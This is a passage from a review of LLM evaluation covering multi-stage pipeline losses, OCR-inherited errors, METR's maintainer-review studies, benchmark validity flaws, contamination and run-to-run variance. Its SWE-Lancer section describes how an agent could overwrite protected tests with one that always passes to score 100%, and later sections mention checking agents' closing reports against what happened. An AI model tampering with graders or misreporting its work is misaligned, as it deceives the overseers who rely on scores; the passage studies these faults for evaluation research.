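| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities and question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

Adding the words "every relationship stated between them" to the list instruction cut the tax from 36.5 points to 7.0. The same words lowered the tax for all nine models on MATH-500 and for three of four on GSM-Hard. Prose was less reliable, helping seven of the nine models on MATH-500 but making little difference to most on GSM-Hard. If the next stage is a spreadsheet that needs a list, a developer can keep the list and add the relationships.

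Wording also had less predictable effects. Taking the mathematical vocabulary out of the three-stage pipeline's instructions cut the tax on MATH-500 by 11.5 to 35 points for each of the seven models that had one. The same change to the four-stage pipeline did not reduce Gemma 3 12B's tax.

Sending the original problem to every stage uses more tokens, so Bu and colleagues also asked which single stage should get it. They built a pipeline with one lossy interface, where the first stage condenses the problem into a list and the second stage reads that list. They then gave the original problem to only one of the two stages. Giving it to the second stage worked better for all seven models on both benchmarks. For Gemma 3 12B on MATH-500, this recovered 23.5 of the 25 points that the full condition recovered. Giving it to the first stage lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, and on MATH-500 it was worse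 than no repair for every model.

This is probably because the writer still follows its instruction to condense, so it omits the same details however much it receives. In the expense pipeline, the reading stage outputs only a list of amounts, so it would leave out the handwritten remark about the clients even if it read the dinner receipt again. The receipt should go to the stage that writes the note.

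Bu and colleagues tried to predict which stage would lose the most, using a rule based on the type of interface and what the next stage was allowed to do. The rule failed on two pipelines they had held back to test it, so they recommend giving the problem back to one stage at a time and measuring the gain. Even when every stage had the problem, the four-stage pipeline beat a single call in only 17 of 104 comparisons, so for these problems and models it was usually better not to split the task.

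### Tasks where splitting hurts and tasks where it helps

Splitting the task into stages also lowered scores on a task closer to office work. In *STARFLOW*, Bechard, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models turn a sketch of a business process, often hand-drawn, into a structured workflow that software can run. Their main score, flow similarity, is 1 for a perfect match and falls with the number of edits needed to correct the model's workflow, relative to the size of the two workflows. GPT-4o scored 0.786 when it went straight from sketch to workflow, and 0.727 when it summarised the sketch in words, turned the summary into an outline and then filled in the details.

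Bechard and colleagues attribute the drop to compounding errors, because a detail missing from the summary will also be missing from the outline. That fits the decomposition tax, but they did not test a pipeline whose later stages also received the sketch, so it is unknown how much of the loss came from the summary. Only the GPT-4o comparison isolates the effect of splitting, because the other pipelines passed GPT-4o's summaries to a model that was not among those tested directly on the sketch.

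Splitting a task into stages helped when the first stage could pass on nearly all the information in the input. Ontalvilla, Ormazabal and Azkune (2025), in *Multimodal LLMs Do Not Compose Skills Optimally Across Modalities*, turned questions from five text benchmarks into images. In direct inference, the model answered from the image in one call. In cascaded inference, it transcribed the image in one call and answered from the transcript in a second. In an oracle condition, the second call received the correct text instead of the transcript. The table gives average accuracy.

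| Model | Direct | Cascaded | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6-Vicuna-13B | 18.93% | 41.12% | 47.86% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 55.40% | 74.46% | 76.98% |
| Molmo-72B | 75.44% | 80.88% | 86.20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.65% | 80.10% | 81.42% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 89.45% | 89.84% | 91.48% |

The images contained only the question, so a good transcript lost little, and models that could both read and reason did better when they did these one at a time. The advantage shrank from 22 points for the weakest model to 0.39 points for the largest Qwen model, and Ontalvilla and colleagues do not consider the smaller figure meaningful. They note that the Qwen and Molmo developers trained their models on documents or mathematics problems in images, so those models had already been trained to read and reason together. Cascading may therefore mainly help models that lack such training. All the models tested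 here date from 2024 or early 2025.

A fixed split can also force a model to use a method it is bad at. Molmo-7B counted the objects in a photograph correctly 58.6% of the time when it counted directly, but only 24.6% of the time when it first had to point out each object and then count the points in its own list. On one of the two image sets, it counted correctly in only 38% of cases even when the list was perfect, compared with 57% when it counted directly. Ontalvilla and colleagues suggest that Molmo's training included counting directly from images.

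### Moving a stage out of the model

Some stages of a pipeline can be ordinary code instead of model calls. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (Gowda, 2026) tests a program that edits 3D scenes in response to requests in everyday language. For each request, the system must identify the objects, the operation and the values to use. At first the model did all of this. Gowda then had code identify the objects and the operation in unambiguous requests, and left the model to supply the values and resolve unclear cases. The table gives overall scores on 88 test requests.

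| Model | Model does everything | Code picks objects and operation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 0.5 billion parameters | 27% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion parameters | 77% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81% | 89% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 89% | 90% |

The smallest model gained 58 points without any training, and the strongest gained one. The smallest model's average reply shrank from 1,385 tokens to 26, and a complete test run fell from 92 seconds to 11, although it made 41 calls instead of 31. A pipeline is faster than a single call if its stages leave the model little to write.

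This design avoids most of the decomposition tax because the model still has the original request alongside the code's results, as in the full condition that Bu and colleagues tested. But code that gives every model the same help can also limit stronger models. With the code, all nine models scored 86% on choosing the operation. Fable 5.1 had scored 100% without help, so the code introduced three errors in 22 items. Fable still did better overall with the code, because the code was better than the model at picking out objects (91% against 68%).

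The code works only because somebody has already named each object. The model still had to name unlabelled objects, and scores on that task ranged from 67% for the smallest model to 100% for the strongest. Gowda measured only this kind of task, and most of the Claude results come from single runs. For the expense report, code is an obvious choice for adding up the amounts and checking the €60 cap, but not for reading a crumpled receipt.

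### Long inputs and long jobs

Splitting a task can also help by reducing what a model has to read. *Bactrainus* (Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles and usually come with ten paragraphs, most of them irrelevant. The paper scored answers by F1, a measure of word overlap that penalises both missing and extra words. Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.5 when given only the sentences it needed and 57.2 when given all the paragraphs. Llama 3.1 70B also dropped, from 80.0 to 58.6.

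Barati and colleagues then compared two setups. In one, a single trained 8-billion-parameter model picked out the sentences and answered the question. In the other, a pipeline, two such models each did one job. On a combined score for sentences and answers, the pipeline got 77.90 and the single model 75.96. Some of the gain may come from training each of the pipeline's models for a single job. Going from two calls to four, with one of the extra calls writing sub-questions, raised the score only to 77.99. These are single runs on a development set that they had consulted repeatedly while choosing their design, so the 0.09 difference is not evidence of an improvement.

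An interface that discards text helps on HotpotQA because most of the text is a distraction, but in the mathematics pipelines the discarded text was part of the problem to be solved. A developer has to know whether the discarded text is needed, and that can change with the length of the job.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models this trade-off for jobs with many steps. An agent that carries its whole history becomes less accurate as the history grows, while an agent that hands a summary to a fresh agent loses some information. If the history did no harm, one agent would do at least as well as any pipeline at every length. If instead a long history lowers the chance of success by 1% at each step and a handoff lowers it by 3%, a handoff after every step does more harm than good, but a handoff every ten steps avoids a loss of up to 10% while adding a loss of only 3%. In one of the paper's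 examples, a pipeline with a handoff after every step never beats a single agent, but one with a handoff every two steps does better on all jobs of 28 steps or more.

The model does not give the size of the two losses for a given system, which is what a developer most needs to know. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) provides some evidence from two recent models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. On command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) and a coding benchmark (NL2Repo), general-purpose methods of dividing work among several agents consistently scored below a single agent. Dividing the work looked more useful on research tasks (Deep Research Bench II) and everyday requests (AgentIF-OneDay). The paper suggests that dividing coding work breaks chains of dependent steps, which are less common when researching several sources.

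Comparisons of this kind can also favour the design that does more work. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave both designs the same budget of reasoning tokens, and single agents matched or beat groups of agents on questions that need several linked facts. The paper's explanation starts from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If a later agent has only a message about the problem, it cannot recover facts that the message left out. This limit does not apply to an agent that also has the original problem, though a single agent may still not use everything in its prompt, as the HotpotQA results show.

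### Clean input and inherited input

A pipeline stage tested on clean input may get a high score and still do badly on the input it receives in use. Anvari (2026), in *From Pixels to Pairs*, measured the difference for models that extract fields such as the date and total from forms and receipts. Five open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters received each document as text in four versions, one from human annotations and one each from the OCR programs PaddleOCR, EasyOCR and Tesseract. The table shows how well Qwen2.5-7B recovered the values on CORD, a set of shop and restaurant receipts. A score of 1 means it recovered every value completely.

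| Source of the text | Score for recovered values |
|---|---|
| Human annotations | 0.87 |
| PaddleOCR | 0.49 |
| EasyOCR | 0.28 |
| Tesseract | 0.15 |

Scores on clean text also did not reliably show which model would do best on OCR output. On a set of scanned forms, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.55 at recovering values from clean text and Mistral-7B scored 0.51, but on PaddleOCR's text Mistral-7B led by 0.37 to 0.35. Across three sets of documents, three OCR programs and three measures, the best model on clean text lost its lead in 10 of 27 comparisons.

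Some errors from one stage become harder to spot after the next stage processes them. On a receipt dated 7/6/2016, PaddleOCR produced the obviously garbled string "7/0z018". Qwen turned it into 7/02/2018, a plausible date that someone checking the output would have no reason to question. On another receipt, the OCR program put a price on the wrong line, and the model then attached wrong prices to three items.

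The size of these losses is a poor guide to current systems, since the models were small and the OCR programs made many errors, partly because they put lines in a different order from the annotators. Anvari also left out models that work directly from the image, so the results don't show whether a single call would have done better. Still, the losses show that a pipeline's extraction stage needs to be tested on text from the OCR program it will be used with.

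### Replacing one stage with perfect output

To find which stage causes failures, an evaluator can run the whole pipeline but replace one stage's output with the correct answer. Suppose the expense pipeline has three stages, which read the receipts, fill in the form and write the note, and it gets 70 of 100 claims right. Tested separately on clean input, the reading stage gets 99% of characters right, the form stage completes 94 of 100 forms correctly and the note stage writes 94 of 100 notes correctly. The evaluator then replaces the stages' outputs with correct ones.

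| Correct output supplied | Stages still running | Claims right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reading, form, note | 70 |
| List of amounts | Form, note | 88 |
| Completed form | Note | 94 |

Supplying the correct amounts rescues 18 claims, so the reading stage causes most of the failures even though it scores highest when the stages are tested separately. Supplying the correct form rescues 24 claims, but 18 of these failed because of misread receipts, which no longer matter once the form is correct. The evaluator therefore has to subtract neighbouring rows to find that the form stage accounts for only 6 failures. The note stage accounts for the last 6.

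The three kinds of test answer different questions.

| Test | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Each stage on clean input | Whether the stage can do its own job | Inherited errors, and details lost between stages |
| The whole pipeline | How often the finished work is right | Which stage to fix |
| The pipeline with correct output for one stage | How many failures that stage and the ones before it cause | Whether the later stages could cope with a less than perfect fix |

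Barati and colleagues' results show how a replacement test can help a developer decide which stage to improve. Their 8-billion-parameter reader scored 86.5 for answers when it received exactly the right sentences and 85.4 when another model had selected them. Perfecting the selection stage would therefore add only about one point, whereas using the 70-billion-parameter model as the reader added more than three. In the study by Ontalvilla and colleagues, cascading, which separates reading and reasoning into different calls, raised Llama 3.2 11B's score by 19 points. Giving the cascaded model correct text added only 2.5 more. The model's reading was mostly good enough, and its main problem was reading and reasoning in the same call.

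Correct output from one stage doesn't always improve the next stage's results. On Anvari's scanned forms, four of the five models found more of the labelled fields in PaddleOCR's text than in the clean text. Anvari had to reconstruct the clean text's line order from the positions of words on the page, and perhaps the OCR program's order suited those models better. An evaluator should therefore supply correct output in the format that the real stage produces. With perfect input, an evaluator also can't see whether a later stage would notice and repair mistakes, as some of Barrak's executors did.

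A benchmark that compares a single call with a pipeline has to grade the finished work, because a single call may leave no list of amounts to check. The benchmark can still include the correct intermediate results for each item so that developers can run replacement tests. Testers can also add the correct amounts to a single call's prompt, which is a form of scaffolding. A narrow suite can include inherited errors too, for example by testing the form stage on lists from a real reading stage. If the form stage sees only the list, it should pass if it adds the amounts correctly, even if one of them is a misread taxi fare. If it also has the photographs, the employer would want it to catch the error.

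## Whether a score on a whole task shows that the work was done well

When we compare a single call with a pipeline by their finished work, we assume that the grader passes good work and fails bad work. Researchers have tested this assumption most thoroughly in software, because automated tests can grade code easily and a project's maintainers can say whether they would accept the same code.

### Code that passes its tests

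METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, compares the two judgements on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. METR gave the tasks to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet and graded its code with tests the developers had written for their own solutions. The agent never saw these tests. Its code passed in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

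METR's researchers then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and looked for faults that would stop the project from using the code as it stood. They found at least three kinds of fault in every attempt, so none was ready to use.

| Fault | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written for the new code | 91% | 100% |
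| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing the tests made a large difference to the first row and little to the others. Four attempts are too few for precise percentages, but tests of what code does can't be expected to reveal much about its documentation. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to repair a passing attempt, a third of the time the whole task had taken. These estimates are rough, and the original developers did not make them. Both projects have hundreds of contributors and strict standards, so a smaller project might have accepted some of the code.

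In March 2026 METR published a larger study in which four maintainers, the people who decide what a project accepts, reviewed 296 code changes by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers came from three projects in SWE-bench Verified and did not know whether a person or a model had written a change. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of the changes. The other 31 had failed, and METR included them to see whether the tests reject good work, which they did on 1 of the 27 tasks involved.

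Maintainers can be inconsistent too. METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged into the code, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model whose changes maintainers accept 34% of the time scores 50%. The adjusted merge rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated test score, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge about half of the changes that pass the tests.

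The 68% is based on only 47 changes, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's intervals leave out. By a rough calculation, the gap would shrink to about 16 points if the true rate were 55% and widen to about 30 if it were 81%, so the automated score is too high in either case.

The second study was more lenient than the first because METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, a problem in every passing attempt in the first study. The maintainers rejected some changes over style, but they also found changes that did not fix the reported bug or that broke other code.

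The agents in the second study had only one attempt at each task, whereas human developers usually get comments and revise their code. METR therefore does not claim that agents are incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The gap shows how far the automated score overstates what a maintainer could use from a single attempt. For a team whose maintainers would send comments back anyway, a change that needs a small correction is more useful than a rejection suggests. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for today's models.

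### Faulty tasks and faulty graders

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which separates two ways a whole-task score can mislead. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can solve a task exactly when it has the ability the task is meant to measure. It has outcome validity if a pass from the grader means that the agent completed the task. METR's gap is a failure of outcome validity. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten widely used agent benchmarks and found flaws in task validity in seven, flaws in outcome validity in seven, and weaknesses in how results were reported in all ten.

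One fault is in how tau-bench, the customer-service benchmark, grades requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. A correct refusal leaves the booking database unchanged, so the grader counts an unchanged database as a success. These requests make up 38% of the airline tasks, so an agent that does nothing scores 38%. An agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. Only 6% of the retail tasks are like this, so the flaw matters much less there. A benchmark of expense claims could have the same problem if it included claims that the model should reject and counted a missing form as a success.

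SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, has another fault. Its test files are in a password-protected archive on the machine where the agent works. The password prevents the agent from reading the tests but not from replacing them. An agent could overwrite them with a test that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. Zhu and colleagues show that this is possible, but not that any published score was obtained this way.

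The two kinds of validity are harder to separate in practice than in the definitions. Zhu and colleagues introduce the tau-bench fault as a failure of task validity, but later list it under checks on the grader. A grader that also checked whether the agent had looked up the ticket and explained the refusal would fix the fault, whichever kind it is.

Faults in a test can lower scores too. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer programs, and 13 of its 46 web browser tasks broke when the websites they relied on changed. This lowered one agent's score on that part of the benchmark by 28 points.

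### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 after experts had screened its 500 tasks for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explains that it no longer reports the score because of faulty tests and contamination.

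OpenAI looked for faulty tests in the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six software engineers review each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which is not in the task description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. For example, one description covers a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

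About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, had estimated only 5% to 10%. They read 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 of them invalid. Both audits looked at tasks that models failed, so they were unlikely to find tests that were too lenient, since those produce passes. METR's maintainers reviewed mostly passing changes and did find tests that were too lenient. A benchmark can have both overly strict and overly lenient tests, and the errors may partly cancel in the overall score even though the verdicts on individual tasks are wrong.

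Contamination means that a model has seen a benchmark's tasks or solutions during training. SWE-bench Verified is especially prone to it because its tasks come from public projects whose code many AI developers use as training data. OpenAI suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

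OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, while another model rated how much they revealed. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the task description for some tasks. GPT-5 had the solution while it asked questions, though a further check looked for cases where it had revealed too much. The examples show that the models had seen certain tasks, but OpenAI does not report how many tasks were affected or how many points this added to any score.

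Strict tests and contamination make each other worse. If a test requires a name that the description doesn't give, a model that has memorized the original fix will pass, while one that works out its own correct fix may fail. A model that solved every sound task and none of the 82 faulty ones would score about 84%. Differences between models scoring near that level may therefore depend on what they have memorized.

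OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks, as a replacement. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and this review confirmed 200 as broken. A separate review by five engineers per task confirmed 249. The reviewers found strict tests, incomplete or misleading descriptions, and tests that covered too little, so that incomplete work could pass. The engineers found this last fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agent-led review found it in 4.1%.

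The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the model with that score must have passed broken tasks making up at least 10% of the benchmark. A pass on a broken task might come from a lenient test, a correct guess at an unstated requirement or a remembered solution. OpenAI says many of the faults arose because developers wrote the descriptions and tests for colleagues who could ask questions, not as self-contained exam questions. It now wants experienced developers to write benchmark tasks specifically for testing models.

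### Whether sources of error multiply

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes a formula for combining the weaknesses of an agent benchmark:

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

V_total is the validity of the whole evaluation. Each term runs from 0 to 1.

| Term | What it covers | How Caban defines it |
|---|---|---|
| V₁ | The tasks | One minus the distance between the benchmark's mix of tasks and the ideal mix |
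| V₂ | Simulated users | Agreement between an agent's results with simulated users and with real ones |
| V₃ | The grading | Agreement between raters, corrected for chance |

If the three terms are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, their product is 0.42, so three moderate weaknesses would leave less than half of the validity. Caban calls the formula a conceptual model, not a theorem, and says it assumes that the three kinds of failure are independent.

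The independence assumption matters for the same reason as in the product rule for steps. Suppose that 20 of 100 expense tasks have an unclear request and 20 have a faulty grader. If the faults are independent, 64 tasks are sound (0.8 × 0.8). If the same 20 tasks have both faults, 80 are sound. The product is therefore not an upper limit, although the formula presents it as one. The only safe upper limit is the smallest term. Caban considers a different kind of dependence, in which models from one company write the tasks, play the users and grade the results. Their shared biases may make separate estimates of the three terms too high. That worry is reasonable, but it does not make the product an upper limit.

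The meaning of the product is also unclear. Shares of sound tasks can be multiplied, but Caban's terms are two kinds of agreement and a distance between two sets of tasks. V_total has no separate definition, so nobody could measure it to check the formula.

Some of the inputs are also doubtful. Caban sets V₁ for the retail part of tau-bench at 0.62 because an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the tasks, but the 38% is for the airline part. The retail figure is 6%, which would give a V₁ of 0.94. Caban sets V₁ for SWE-bench at 0.59 because better tests changed 41% of the positions on a leaderboard. This doesn't measure the share of faulty tasks, since a few of them can reorder models with similar scores. Zhu and colleagues cite an estimate that agents can pass 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct fix.

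In tau-bench, a language model plays the customer. Caban uses an earlier study with real people to estimate V₂ at 0.88 for speakers of Standard American English and 0.80 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated customers may therefore predict an agent's results less well for some groups than for others.

Caban could not give V₃, which depends on agreement between raters, for any of the benchmarks. SWE-bench, tau-bench and OSWorld decide each result with a fixed rule, such as running a set of tests. There is no second rater, so agreement is undefined. WebArena uses a language model to grade some answers, but nobody has published a comparison of those grades with human ones. A fixed rule can also be consistently wrong. In Caban's example, a grader that searches for the word "Paris" will always accept an answer that says Paris is not the capital of France.

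An evaluator can instead check a fixed rule against the judgments of competent people, as METR did with its maintainers. Caban reports another such comparison, by Gurram, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two people agreed with each other at 0.835. A grader that searched for matching text agreed with them at 0.049, and a small language model at 0.567. The text-matching grader was more consistent than the model but much less accurate. Such comparisons seem to be uncommon. Of 55 papers on evaluation that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement, though Caban chose the papers to illustrate different problems, not as a random sample.

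### Running the same task again

Even a sound grader scores only one attempt at a time. On an expense reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first attempt and 0.10 on its third. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. Claude Opus also had a best score of 0.80, so anyone comparing only the best attempts would have rated Qwen and Opus equally.

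Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation by running three models in two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified at two randomness settings, with ten runs per configuration. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Making the models always choose the most likely word did not remove the variation, because small differences in hardware calculations can still change a word. The runs usually diverged within the first few percent of the text, and the agents then took different approaches.

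Two measures of consistency are pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the estimated chance that all k succeed.

| Agent | One attempt | At least one of five (pass@5) | All five (pass^5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |

If Devstral-2 had a 63.5% chance of solving every task, it would pass all five attempts only about 10% of the time. It actually does so 49.1% of the time, because it solves many tasks almost every time and others almost never. The right measure depends on how people use the agent. Someone who can recognise a correct solution can use pass@5, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A company that needs the same report every week depends on pass^5, which requires all five to succeed. An employer who runs each expense claim once, without checking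 the result, needs the single-attempt pass rate.

Repeating an evaluation enough times to detect a small gain can be expensive. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues implies that an evaluator needs about 9 runs to detect a two-point gain and about 36 to detect a one-point gain. Song and colleagues estimate that one run of SWE-bench Verified with Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs about $595, so 36 runs would cost more than $21,000.

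A steady overall score can also hide unsteady results on individual tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one coding model, GLM-5.1, whose overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Of the 32 test cases, the model passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and passed the other 16 in some runs but not others. These differences cancelled in the average, but a user with one of those 16 tasks would not have known whether the model would succeed.

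Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, used four checks. They reran the grader on the saved output, looked for the calculation behind each correct answer, compared the agent's closing message with what had happened, and ran each task five times to see whether the result stayed in the same band of pass, partial credit or fail. Of the recorded passes, 19 of 84 on *Agents' Last Exam* and 76 of 180 on Terminal-Bench satisfied all four checks.

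These figures understate the share of passes in which the work was good. A correct piece of work counts as untrusted if later attempts fail or if the grader can't be rerun. An answer with no visible calculation isn't proof of cheating either, as Sediqin and colleagues acknowledge. Their stability check also gave inconsistent results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed band on 25% of tasks in one round of repeats and on 46% in another that used a subset of the same tasks. Instability was the main reason for rejection on Terminal-Bench. It doesn't make a correct expense claim less useful to an employer, but it is a reason to check the next one.

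### Which of these faults narrow tests share

Many benchmarks leave out uncertainty, not only those that test whole tasks. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 16.0% reported uncertainty estimates or used statistical tests to compare results. Few of the 445 used complete real-world tasks, so most of those that left out uncertainty were other kinds of benchmark.

| Fault | In whole tasks | In narrow tests |
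|---|---|---|
| Grader too strict | Tests require a function name that nobody specified | Exact matching rejects a correct answer in another format |
| Grader too lenient | Tests pass code that maintainers would reject | A recognition score of 0.996 hides a wrong fare |
| Contamination | Models recall fixes from public projects | Models may have memorised published questions |
| Variation between runs | Agents take different approaches to the same problem | Answers vary too, but repeating them is cheap |
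| Changing surroundings | Websites change and break the tasks | Rare, because the items are fixed text or images |
| Tampering | An agent overwrites the tests | Rare, because the model usually only returns an answer |

Exact matching is the most common way of scoring, used for at least some items in 81.3% of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed. They also point out that models do noticeably worse on new questions written to resemble GSM8K, which suggests that contamination has raised scores on the original. Narrow tests can also lack task validity. AIME problems, for example, use convenient numbers because students take the competition without calculators, so a model's score is weak evidence of how well it calculates with awkward numbers.

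Narrow tests are much easier to repair. An evaluator who suspects contamination in an arithmetic test can generate a thousand new sums with a few lines of code and know that the answers are right. Replacing a contaminated software task requires another real bug, a fair description and tests that accept every good solution, and OpenAI found that many flaws remained even after several experts had screened each task.

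Narrow tests also partly avoid METR's problem, because a correct sum needs no documentation or approval from a maintainer. The problem returns when someone uses the score as evidence of how well a model would do a job.

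## How many test scores are combined into one number

Most people compare models using a composite index, which gives each model a single number, instead of reading dozens of test scores. Whoever builds the index has to choose the tests, put their scores on one scale, decide how much each test counts, choose a rule for combining the scores and decide how to handle missing ones. Any of these choices can change which model comes first.

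### Averages, products and minimums

Suppose two models take the three narrow tests for the expense report, and each score is the percentage of items the model gets right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 90 | 70 |
| Calculation | 90 | 70 |
| Summarisation | 30 | 70 |
| Arithmetic mean | 70 | 70 |
| Geometric mean | 62 | 70 |
| Minimum | 30 | 70 |

The geometric mean is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, and uneven scores pull it down.

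The arithmetic mean suits skills that can replace one another, because a point gained on one test makes up for a point lost on another. It also suits a stream of separate small jobs. If an office sends out equal numbers of receipts to transcribe, sums to add and notes to write, a model that averages 70% across the three skills would get 70% of the jobs right.

A complete expense report needs all three skills, so the geometric mean or the minimum suits this task better. If errors are independent, A gets 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3, or 24%, of reports right and B gets 34%. The geometric mean always ranks models in the same order as this product. The minimum is an upper limit on the share of reports a model gets right, since A can't complete more reports than it can write notes for. CrossEval found that scores on paired capabilities lie near or below the score on the weaker one, which also favours these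 two rules.

Neither rule gives the actual success rate, which depends on how much the errors overlap. Even if combining the skills caused no extra errors, A could get anywhere from 10% to 30% of reports right, and B from 10% to 70%.

### From HELM to a single number

HELM, which Stanford researchers introduced in 2022, was an early attempt to test language models broadly under one framework. According to *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), HELM covers 42 scenarios, half of which earlier benchmarks did not include, and uses up to seven metrics, including fairness. Each model therefore gets a grid of scores. Later projects adapted the approach, including HELM Finance for financial questions and SEA-HELM for five south-east Asian languages.

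Dalerci and colleagues built MÖVE for German public administration and added criteria such as energy use and the openness of the provider. None of the 39 models they tested led on every criterion. Combining the results into one number would mean deciding how much electricity a better summary is worth, and a ministry might not want to leave that to a benchmark builder.

Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines nine test scores into one number, a weighted average in which each of four categories counts for a quarter of the total.

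| Category | Tests and weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase, simulated business projects (15%); AutomationBench-AA, workflows across business apps (5%); GDP.pdf, questions about long documents (5%) |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0, changes to real software projects (15%); Terminal-Bench 4.0, command-line jobs (10%) |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science, research tasks (15%); CritPt v2, hard physics problems (10%) |
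| General | AA-Omniscience, factual questions with a penalty for invented answers (15%); HLE-Diamond, expert exam questions (10%) |

Composite tasks, in which an agent works through a job, make up 60% of the Artificial Analysis index. Several of these tests have strict scoring rules. A code change in FrontierCode scores zero if it fails any blocking check, and a workflow in AutomationBench-AA scores zero if the agent does something forbidden. The index still lets a good result on one test make up for a bad result on another.

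A single overall score can hide large differences between a model's abilities. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka lists Mistral Large 4 with an overall score of 26.0, but it scores 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general questions. A buyer who relied on the overall score would underrate the model for office documents, and a scientific laboratory would overrate it for research.

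When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 on 27 October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. The company's November page on Claude Fable 5.2 ranks that model first at its highest setting.

### Replacing the tests

An index has to change its tests as models improve. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because the best models had nearly reached its ceiling. Version 5 of the index removed three more tests, including the company's version of GDPval. Tests with private questions or answers, which are harder to train on, now make up 60% of the index.

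Each change to the tests makes new scores incomparable with earlier ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in June that Claude Fable 5 led version 4.1 of its index with 60 points. Four months later, the leader of version 5 had 58. The top score fell because the tests had changed, so the drop is not evidence that models got worse. Artificial Analysis has started a separate Progress Index to track models over time.

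A builder can also let a formula choose the tests. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, combined published scores from 452 benchmarks for 288 models to help banks compare them. The weight of each benchmark is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1:

weight = discrimination × coverage × recency

Discrimination is the spread of scores among the ten best recent models, coverage is the share of recent models with a score, and recency depends on how new those models are. A benchmark with values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054, so it hardly counts, although it separates the best models well. Old tests lose influence without anyone having to remove them.

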